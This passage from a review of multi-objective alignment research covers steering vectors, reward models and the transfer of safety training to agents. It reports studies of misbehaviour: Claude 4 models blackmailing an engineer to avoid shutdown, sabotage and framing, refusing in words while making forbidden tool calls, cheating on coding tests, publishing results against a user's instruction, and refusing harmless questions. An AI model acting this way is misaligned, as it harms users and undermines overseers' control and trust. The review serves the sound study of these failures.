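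A probe that predicts choices on new topics may still not show how the model makes them. When Gilg and colleagues added the first direction to one task's activations and subtracted it from the other's, the chance that Gemma chose the task with the added direction rose to about 99 per cent. Reversing the signs lowered that task's chance to about 1 per cent. Yet deleting the direction left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, so Gemma can choose without it. Oddly, deleting a random direction changed more choices, between 4 and 25 per cent. Gilg and colleagues think the choice probably depends on many directions at once. On Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than on Gemma, but steering along its direction had little effect in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Steering moved choices by at most 6 percentage points at a strength similar to that used on Gemma, and by at most 17 points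 at up to 40 times that strength.

Changing the model can also stop a probe from working. When the team instructed Gemma to play different characters, the probe trained on its default behaviour still carried some information. With an evil character, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.24 with the character's utilities, even though those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default ones. The transfer nearly vanished when the team fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. The probe trained on the default version scored 0.94 on that version but −0.10 on the sadistic one, and the probe trained on the sadistic version scored 0.71 on that version but 0.05 on the default. On a small Llama model, by contrast, a probe partly carried over to eleven milder fine-tuned characters. A developer who retrains a model for a new objective therefore can't know whether an old probe still works without testing it.

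The same direction can also have different effects in different contexts. On open-ended questions, steering along it raised the evil character's malice from 3.1 to 4.9 on a judge's scale, but left the default assistant at its bottom. A name such as "malice" would therefore describe the direction's effect on the evil character but not on the default assistant.

### Steering with internal directions

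A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to a model's activations while it writes, to strengthen some quality. With one vector per objective, the amounts added can serve as preference weights. In *Alignment, Simplified*, Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024) did this with AlignEZ, which finds several directions for each objective by comparing contrasting answers the model has written itself. They tested preference weights from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. When humour was one of the two objectives, the reward scores followed the weights closely. With helpfulness and harmlessness, the weights had little effect, which Adila and colleagues attribute to overlap between the two sets of directions.

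A simplified version with one direction per objective shows why overlap matters. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between two directions of length 1, so that $c$ is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. Adding $\alpha$ of the first and $1-\alpha$ of the second moves the activations along the first direction by

$$\alpha + c\,(1-\alpha).$$

Increasing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 raises this movement from 0.1 to 0.9 if $c$ is 0, but only from 0.82 to 0.98 if $c$ is 0.8.

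The overlap is surprising because helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated negatively in Fu and colleagues' tests, but some of it may come from the prompts that Adila and colleagues used to find the directions. In its basic form, their method, AlignEZ, contrasts a helpful agent with a harmful one, so the resulting directions mix the two qualities from the start. Directions nearly at right angles would not prove that the qualities are independent either. Gilg and colleagues' probes for different characters had an average cosine of only 0.09 and still predicted one another's choices to some extent.

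Steering can be unreliable even without a change of domain. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often reversed. Vectors meant to represent the same behaviour also often pointed in different directions. Steering worked better when the activation differences between positive and negative examples all pointed in roughly the same direction.

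In the most common type of steering failure in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the activations for the prompt point away from the concept's direction. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model doesn't represent the concept for that prompt. The prevalence of this failure ranged from 30 to 90 per cent across three model families. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) hypothesises that the arrangement of the activations may change with the topic, style or task, so that a direction learned on one kind of text no longer fits another.

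If a vector has less effect in a new domain, a developer might add more of it, but this may make the text worse. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger steering of Gemma and Qwen models increased the tendency towards the target concept until the effect levelled off, while the text became less coherent and less suited to the task. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline in quality to activations leaving the region that the model normally uses, where later layers no longer process them reliably.

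Successful steering doesn't single out one internal explanation, because different vectors can have nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a steering vector with a version that had an extra component added at right angles to it. The outputs mostly differed little, including when the topic or genre changed. The largest differences, about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, appeared on familiar prompts, and the paper attributes them to a noisy classifier. Steering that works in a new domain is therefore good evidence that the vector controls the output, but weaker evidence that the model uses that vector to represent the quality being steered.

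### A steering vector with the wrong name

*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) tested whether control learned on one task also works on a related one. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would if asked in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The training data came from factual questions with more than one valid answer, such as the nationality of someone with dual citizenship, where the model's usual answer depended on the language. Manev compared DPO and a steering vector with a simple prompt to adopt the perspective of someone from the target culture. On held-out factual questions, all three methods moved the answers closer to those given in the target language in most comparisons.

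Manev then used the same settings on 150 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, written in English, in which one option reflected the target culture.

| Method | Choices that reflected the target culture |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 32.7% |
| Prompt | 86.0% |
| Steering vector | 33.3% |
| DPO | 32.7% |

The steering vector beat no intervention by only one question. The cultural test shows that the vector changed a set of preferences about facts, which is narrower than "the German perspective", the name a developer might have given it after the factual test. Steering could also disturb answers that needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 ordinary factual subjects and better for 36, whereas DPO changed such answers very little.

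The prompt had an advantage because it named the perspective that the cultural questions measured, while DPO and the steering vector had learned only from factual contrasts. DPO generalised better in the other direction. After training on the cultural questions, it moved the factual answers towards the target in all nine comparisons, although only two changes were statistically significant. The narrow training data may therefore explain as much of the failure as the methods do.

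The result also leaves open whether preference weights in a prompt will work in a new domain. Gemma could presumably draw on plenty of text about German life, but a model has to learn what "harmlessness 0.7" means from the examples in its alignment training. And Manev tested only one model.

### What separate scores can still reveal

Separate scores may still help a developer identify what has gone wrong. Suppose a reward model's overall agreement with human raters falls from 90 to 80 per cent in a new domain. The developer cannot tell why from that figure alone. But if agreement on helpfulness has stayed at 89 per cent while agreement on harmlessness has dropped from 91 to 62, the developer knows which part to repair.

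In Janiak and colleagues' results, the ORPO model's safety score similarly fell sharply on one pair of new datasets while its factuality score rose slightly. An outside judge supplied those scores, but a reward model's own attribute scores are harder to interpret, because a drop in the average harmlessness score in a new domain may mean that the answers have become more harmful or that the scorer has stopped working properly. Only human labels or another independent check can distinguish the two.

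A single fault may also distort several attribute scores at once. SMORM's scores share a network, so a change in the network's features can affect all of them. ArmoRM corrects scores by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each, so an error in the verbosity score spreads to every corrected score. A developer would have to examine the raw scores to find the source.

Researchers could test whether separate scores help diagnose faults by introducing a known fault. They could retrain a reward model's harmlessness score on reversed labels, much as Puri and Prakash did with medical advice, and let the training alter the shared network. People who know the new domain would then compare pairs of answers on each quality separately. If the scores are useful for diagnosis, the model's agreement with these people should fall mainly on harmlessness. When the test is repeated for each of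 the other qualities, agreement should fall mainly on the one whose labels were reversed.

For a fair comparison, the test also needs a reward model with a single score and the same kind of fault. A developer with the same human labels could notice that the single score fails mostly on pairs that differ in harmlessness. Separate scores would have an advantage only if they helped the developer locate the fault more often or with fewer labels.

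## Does the failure appear in large deployed models?

Most of the experiments described so far used open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train much larger models on far more preference data, so a weakness in a small Llama model tuned on one dataset might not appear in a commercial assistant. It is also harder to look for there, because the companies don't publish most of their data and outsiders often can't tell which prompts are new to the model.

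None of the studies discussed here tests adjustable preference weights in a deployed model. Developers have tested a related kind of transfer, from conversation to agent tasks, in which a model uses tools such as email or a database to act for a user. The outputs change as well as the prompts, because the model now takes actions, and these can do harm even if the text around them is harmless. If a fixed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness fails in agent tasks, adjustable weights will probably fail too, but a fixed balance that holds doesn't prove that adjustable weights would keep their effect.

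### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six widely used models in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They gave each model simulated tools and requests designed to make it use them in a forbidden way, then checked every tool call against fixed rules. One model queried patient data and exported a document while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols.

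The table gives percentages of all such requests. The safety reminder was an extra instruction to check that an action is authorised before calling a tool.

| Model | No forbidden call | No forbidden call, with reminder | Refusal in text plus forbidden call, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 7 |
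| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 4 |

Claude's lead comes mostly from not using tools. Without the reminder, it made no tool call in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided a forbidden call only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira also judged refusals by the final message, so a model counted as refusing may in some cases have already looked at the data. The study shows that what deployed models say can differ from what they do, but it can't establish that safety training in chat failed to carry over to tool use, because it did not vary the training.

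*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind online DPO) compared matching requests with and without tools in five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools, depending on the model. Size did not predict the result. The figure was 23 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B and 10 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Command R model, which rarely called tools. The tool versions of the requests named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording.

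Only one of these studies, *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), trained the models. It fine-tuned small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then measured how often they fetched a web page to help with such requests. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the models did this less often, but did not stop, and still used the tool for harmless requests. So text training can partly carry over to actions, although each result rests on a single training run.

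Their study also shows why counting tool calls isn't enough. Before any such training, Mistral-7B fetched the page for 8 per cent of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67 per cent, mostly from memory.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a developer, in an investigation of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In a set of fictional scenarios, a model working as an agent could protect itself or its goal by acting unethically. For example, it might learn that an engineer plans to shut it down and also find evidence of the engineer's affair. Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail. At that time, most of their training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was ordinary chat, without any agent tasks that used tools.

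Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The alignment training might have accidentally rewarded the misbehaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the alignment training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction. They favour the third explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character it normally plays. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that a scaled-down version of the alignment training reduced misbehaviour only slightly in a smaller model and stopped helping early on.

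The evidence against accidental rewards as a cause is stronger than the evidence against the influence of other training. Misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning in a later experiment, but all the tasks targeted harmlessness, so the experiment can't show whether training in coding, for instance, contributed to the problem in Claude 4.

The team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets to see what would reduce misbehaviour. The last column gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

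| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also tends to explain its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The article's introduction gives the last figure as zero. In this dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice without using tools. A small amount of chat data therefore changed how the model acted as an agent. This complicates the explanation of Claude 4's failure, since a lack of agent data can't be the whole cause if better chat data can fix the failure.

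Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training answers matter more than the actions. In the second and third rows, the assistant makes the same good choice, so something besides the choice must explain the drop from 15 to 3 per cent. But the researchers produced the better answers by giving the model extra instructions, which may have changed more than the reasons. Similarly, the most important step in making the advice dataset was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent. The experiments show that the quality of the answers matters, but they don't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements.

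Training on scenarios similar to the test improved results on that test but not on a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

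The team also added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts to ordinary chat tasks used in reinforcement learning, while leaving the user's request unchanged. The tools were never useful, yet behaviour in the agent scenarios improved faster. The effect was small, and because the tools and system prompts changed together, the result doesn't show which helped.

### Teaching principles before examples

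If reasons matter, a developer could teach them before showing the model any examples. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

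Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show how such documents can influence what a model learns from examples. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that attributed a preference for certain cheeses to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed it to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

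The chats about cheese were consistent with two explanations, as was the invented harmlessness data, in which warnings and withheld details always went together. The earlier documents determined which explanation the model extended to new subjects.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agent scenarios like those used with Claude. The training examples were single-turn conversations, so the agent tasks were unfamiliar. Training on documents and then examples cut misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on examples that included the model's reasoning, cut it to 48 and 14 per cent respectively. When the researchers used far more examples with reasoning on Qwen3-32B, misbehaviour came close to zero with or without the documents, so the documents added little. Both models are larger than most in this field,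 but neither is a frontier model.

They also compared two ways of expanding a document that contained five rules. One version explained the values behind each rule, and the other, of equal length, added more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the five rules alone, 12 per cent with the more detailed rules and 2 per cent with the explanations.

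A larger-scale experiment had a mostly negative result. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action and the second on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

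On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the first two did about equally well, and neither did worse than the third. On agent tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The documents also described why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons is not always enough. Li and colleagues' large improvements needed both documents and examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI deliberately left out the examples. This may explain much of the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with stories followed only by general chat training. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because in OpenAI's own blackmail test the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better than the other two.

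### Training in one domain that improved others

OpenAI has also reported a broad positive result. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations used to reward 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model started from the same point and received the same amount of training, all of it on the usual data.

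The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Improvements were statistically significant on 30 tests and declines on three. Deception in tool use also decreased, although the team had not trained the model for good behaviour with tools.

To test transfer between domains, the researchers repeated the experiment with a model trained only on conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating in code. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose considerably, from 0.14 to 0.40, but it still cheated often. Training without any health or science conversations also improved answers to health questions.

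This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new domains, since the two models differed only in a small part of their data. Puri and Prakash found the reverse in reward models, where harmful behaviour spread. However, the transfer here was mostly to new prompts and kinds of task rather than to new objectives, since the model was trained for honesty and many of the tests measured honesty.

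Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested a simple form of control, instructing both models to play a role. Playing someone who gives bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. Playing a careful and helpful medical role raised both scores by about 0.09. The training therefore made the model harder to steer towards harm without making it less responsive to the helpful role. Likewise, a user might have less effect by lowering a weight on harmlessness than by raising it, but the team did not test numerical weights.

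The trait-trained model also withstood later training on bad medical advice better than a comparison model did. Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in a shorter account that the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might be responsible for some of the benefit.

### What developers see in use

Reports from actual use cover longer and messier tasks than most experiments, but they seldom isolate a cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. One user told it to post its results only in an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for public submission, and the model published the results. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed such failures, and the company paused access to the model.

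OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training them to remember instructions produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, but OpenAI changed the tests, the training and the monitoring in the same period and did not publish a controlled comparison. If forgetting is a common cause of the failure, it would especially affect methods that write preference weights into the prompt, because the model could forget the weights partway through a task.

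Overall averages can hide a problem that occurs only in agent tasks. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the model's overall misbehaviour about as low as its predecessor's, but found that it more often took excessive initiative when operating a computer.

Training on agent tasks can also affect conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an intermediate model trained on tasks in which it sometimes had to ask a simulated customer for missing information. The model then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers responded by adding two penalties to the helpfulness reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer. These penalties adjust the balance between qualities, but the developers added them during training, after noticing the problem, and the change applies to every user.

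## Which remedies make multi-objective control more robust, and to what?

Beam's developers repaired a fault they had already noticed, and the remedies proposed for multi-objective systems are similarly specific. Each protects against one kind of change, such as a difficult weight setting or a new standard of quality, and researchers test it mainly against that change.

### Weight settings that training neglects

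Gupta and colleagues had to choose the mix of training weights to suit each task. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the best mix depends on the objectives. They drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to 1. With two objectives, the distribution has two parameters. If both are 0.5, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and if both are 5, most are near one half. Mostly balanced weights were enough to produce a full trade-off curve between harmlessness and helpfulness. With humour and helpfulness, mostly balanced weights made the curve collapse, and mostly extreme weights restored it.

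Their method, MAESTRO, changes the sampling during training. Its goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\alpha$ for the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and $J_{\mathbf{w}}$ for the average weighted score when the prompt asks for weights $\mathbf{w}$. The model is trained to do well on the distribution of weights that suits it least. An ordinary average can hide a neglected setting. Suppose an update raises the weighted score by one point for 90 per cent of draws and lowers it by one point for the rest, which were already the worst served. The average rises by 0.8 points, but the worst case gets worse by a full point.

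Training starts with every weight setting equally likely. At each step, the current model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. MAESTRO converts each reward score to a number between 0 and 1 that roughly shows the answer's rank among the eight, then takes the weighted sum. It makes settings with low sums more likely by updating each Dirichlet parameter:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i\, e^{-\eta\, g_i}$$

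Here $g_i$ estimates how much the average sum would rise if $\alpha_i$ grew, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The model then answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO trains it on the results. PPO uses the raw scores, not the ranks, so an objective with widely spread scores can still have too much influence on the model.

A setting can have a low weighted score even if training hasn't neglected it. In the cleaning-products example, the best possible total is 0.90 when all the weight is on one objective but only 0.66 when the weight on harmlessness is 0.4. Even a perfect model would score lowest there, so MAESTRO would keep sampling that setting. Lee and colleagues found much lower totals near the balanced settings, and they infer that the sampling concentrated there. That makes it surprising that MAESTRO avoids the collapse that mostly balanced sampling caused for humour.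 The reason may be that its sampling starts out uniform and shifts gradually, but the paper doesn't plot how the distribution changed.

The table gives results on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related prompts, averaged over five training runs of Llama-2-7B. The lowest total is each method's weighted score at the setting where it performed worst. Panacea is an earlier method that builds the objectives' weights into the network's layers.

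| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: hypervolume / lowest total | Humour and helpfulness: hypervolume / lowest total | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter averaging | 8.8 / 0.29 | 5.5 / 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.5 / 0.41 | 7.0 / 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 6.6 / 0.02 | 4.5 / −0.05 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.7 / 0.32 | 4.5 / 0.20 | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 10.6 / 0.76 | 8.9 / 1.08 | 9.0 |

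MAESTRO's worst setting is much better than any other method's worst setting, and MAESTRO takes less than half the resources to train. Its adaptive sampling accounts for only part of this lead. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed sampling on HH-RLHF, the best fixed choice covered about the same range of harmlessness and helpfulness, with somewhat lower scores. The difference was larger when the two objectives were humour and helpfulness.

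MAESTRO's advantage nearly disappeared on Reddit summaries. Its hypervolume was 1.48, compared with 1.47 for Bone Soups, and its lowest total ranked fourth of the five methods. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness conflict much less than those for dialogue, so there was little trade-off for any method to cover.

The choice of base model may also affect the ranking. When Lee and colleagues reimplemented Gupta and colleagues' online DPO method on Llama-2-7B, its trade-off curve stayed collapsed after four passes through the data. They attribute this to their own setting, since the original experiments used a larger model and longer training.

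Lee and colleagues also tested MAESTRO on objectives it had not been trained for. They took a model trained for harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the instructions in the prompt, to ask for humour and helpfulness. The results covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's with the same prompts. The team concludes that the model had learned to follow preferences given in the prompt.

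The test is weaker than it looks because helpfulness appears in both pairs. The instructions and the classifier both treat humour as short and casual, while helpfulness means thorough, detailed replies. A model that had only learned to write less when the helpfulness weight falls could therefore cover part of the new range.

In another test, Lee and colleagues rescored the same answers with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while RiC's curve fell far behind. On HH-RLHF, however, all the methods produced models that refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The training reward model had rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalised them. MAESTRO's sampling can't correct this, because it relies on the training reward models.

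Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails a cleaner test because its prompts are harmful, so refusing them is correct. But their example from BeaverTails is the question about animals to hunt for fun, which the model refused when harmlessness had full weight. None of these tests used prompts from an unfamiliar dataset.

### Neglect of one objective

MAESTRO still needs someone to choose the weights. RMOD, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, introduced, chooses them during generation so that no objective falls too far behind. It uses value functions, which are networks that predict an answer's final score on each objective from the part written so far. At each step, a frozen language model drafts several continuations, usually 16 drafts of 16 tokens each, and the value functions score them. RMOD then finds the least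 favourable weights:

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}}\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda \sum_i w_i V_i(z)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $z$ is a possible continuation, $V_i(z)$ is its predicted score on objective $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how far the method may depart from the frozen model's usual text. RMOD adds the draft with the highest weighted sum to the answer, then repeats the process.

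In this invented example, $\lambda$ is large, so the expression depends mostly on the best draft.

| Draft | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total at equal weights | Total with 0.6 on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Equal weights select draft A, which is the least harmless. Draft B has a total of 0.50 whatever the weights, so the best total can't go below 0.50. The best total falls to 0.50 when the weight on harmlessness is about 0.6, and RMOD then selects B. But RMOD uses a weighted sum, so it can't select a compromise in a gap in the Pareto front.

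Son and colleagues report that a larger $\lambda$ concentrated the weights on the worst objective, while a smaller one kept them nearly equal. This pattern probably comes from their approximate search, which starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when $\lambda$ is small. In the exact formula, a very small $\lambda$ would instead put all the weight on the objective with the lowest average score.

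The test of RMOD used Gemma-2-2B and 1,024 held-out prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4o scored each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower score of the frozen model's answer.

| Method | Win rate on the weaker quality |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's answers | 57.9% |
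| Same decoding with equal weights | 57.6% |
| GRPO with equal weights | 54.6% |
| DPO with equal weights | 52.8% |

The worst-case weights beat equal weights by only 1.5 percentage points, about the size of the sampling error. Most of the gain over the frozen model seems to come from drafting and selecting, whatever the weights. RMOD's lead was clearer on the reward models that supplied the value functions' training data. There it averaged 1.27 on the weaker quality, compared with 1.12 for equal weights.

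Answers chosen as the best of 16 by helpfulness alone won 58.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as RMOD's, while those chosen by harmlessness alone won 51.1 per cent. Son and colleagues attribute the poor result from selecting by harmlessness to over-optimisation of its reward model. The reward models' scores indicated that harmlessness needed improvement, but by GPT-4o's judgements, selecting by helpfulness did far more for the weaker quality. A method that protects the worst objective therefore has to identify that objective correctly.

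RMOD needs scores that are comparable across objectives, which may be harder to get in a new domain. Adding ten points to every harmlessness score doesn't change which draft wins under fixed weights, but under RMOD it would make harmlessness seem to need no attention and shift the weight to helpfulness. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine such a constant. Son and colleagues adjusted the scores on UltraFeedback using their average and spread in the training data, but those figures may be wrong for a new domain such as contracts. They took their test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the experiments don't show how often this problem occurs in new domains.

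RMOD takes 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same decoding with fixed weights and 0.32 for ordinary generation. Fine-tuning a model on 16,000 of RMOD's answers restores the ordinary speed and keeps most of the gain. With either version, users cannot control the balance between objectives.

### Prompts that need different weights

*Preference Orchestrator* predicts a separate set of weights for each prompt. It assumes that answers people preferred already strike the right balance. It scores each preferred answer $y^+$ with all the reward models and turns the scores into target weights:

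$$w_i^*(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j(x,\,y^+)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. A small network then learns to predict these weights from the prompt alone. A developer can use the predicted weights to train a language model, or as defaults for users who don't enter any.

The formula gives the most weight to the qualities on which a good answer scores highest, which need not be the ones that matter most. If $\tau$ is 1 and a good cake recipe scores 2 for harmlessness and 1 for helpfulness, harmlessness gets 73 per cent of the weight, although almost any recipe would be harmless. The weights also depend on the arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores. If the two scores are equal, adding 2 to every harmlessness score raises the weight on harmlessness from 50 to 88 per cent.

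Even so, a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained on UltraFeedback with predicted weights beat one trained with equal weights on three outside benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, its win rate was 63.5 per cent, compared with 44.2 per cent for equal weights. Equal weights were a weak baseline, however, since supervised fine-tuning alone reached 48.5 per cent and WPO, a relative of DPO, reached 62.0 per cent.

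These benchmarks are the only evidence of how the method performs on prompts from outside its training datasets, but they don't test the predictor on those prompts. The developers used the predicted weights during training, and the finished model answered the benchmark prompts without them. GPT-4o also judged the answers' overall quality, not the balance between objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the four UltraFeedback objectives largely agree with one another, so choosing the right balance matters less for these objectives than for helpfulness and harmlessness.

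On unfamiliar prompts, a badly predicted weight can be worse than a fixed one. In the earlier example, with prompts split evenly between ideal harmlessness weights of 0.2 and 0.8, a fixed weight of 0.5 had a minimum loss of $0.18c$. A predictor's minimum loss is zero when it chooses correctly, but $0.72c$ when it chooses 0.2 where 0.8 is needed. By this measure, the predictor is worse than the fixed weight if it is wrong on more than a quarter of prompts.

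The paper's theorem doesn't rule this out. As printed, it gives a minimum loss for both fixed and predicted weights. The minimum for predicted weights shrinks as the training data grow, but a small minimum doesn't guarantee a small loss. A developer could test the predictor by asking people who know the new domain to choose between answers written with different weights, then comparing their choices with its predictions.

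### A changed standard of quality

If cooks and engineers want different things from an answer, changing the weights may not help, because the reward models themselves apply the wrong standard. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, propose a reward model that adapts without retraining. A cooking forum could supply up to 16 pairs of answers with the better one in each pair marked. The model reads these before it scores a new answer, just as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

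The model produces a quality score $u$ and a confidence score $s$ for each answer. For a pair, it combines them into

$$\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l), \qquad \kappa = \mathrm{softplus}(s_w) + \mathrm{softplus}(s_l) + 1,$$

where $\mathrm{softplus}(s) = \log(1 + e^s)$. The first quantity is the usual Bradley–Terry probability that the winner is better. The second says how certain the model is of that probability. Training makes the recorded rankings more probable but penalises confident predictions, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows.

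Ordinary reward-model training can always reduce its loss on a correctly ranked pair by widening the winner's lead. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss has a finite optimum instead. With their uniform starting assumption and a penalty strength of 1, the optimum is

$$\mu^* = \frac{N+1}{N+2},$$

or 67 per cent with one example and 94 per cent with 16. They say that this guarantees protection against over-optimisation. That is too strong, because the result concerns the loss on training pairs. It limits how large a lead the loss rewards but doesn't ensure that the model ranks unfamiliar answers correctly.

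Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on Skywork's preference data and tested them on other data. With more examples, accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5 to 70.8 per cent. On safety comparisons with conflicting preferences, hypervolume rose by 4 per cent. This is direct evidence that a reward model can adapt to a new standard, although the gain was much smaller when preferences conflicted. The examples adapt only the reward model, so a developer would still have to use it to select among drafts or retrain the language model.

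### Interference between objectives

*OrthAlign* (2025) is designed to keep training for one objective from undoing progress on another. It restricts the updates for different objectives to subspaces of the parameters that are at right angles to each other. A simplified two-parameter version shows the principle, though not the full method.

The earlier gradients were (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness. To a first approximation, a step of (4, 0) raises helpfulness by 16 units and lowers harmlessness by 4. If training removes the part of the step that runs along the harmlessness gradient, the remaining step is (2, 2), which raises helpfulness by 8 and leaves harmlessness unchanged.

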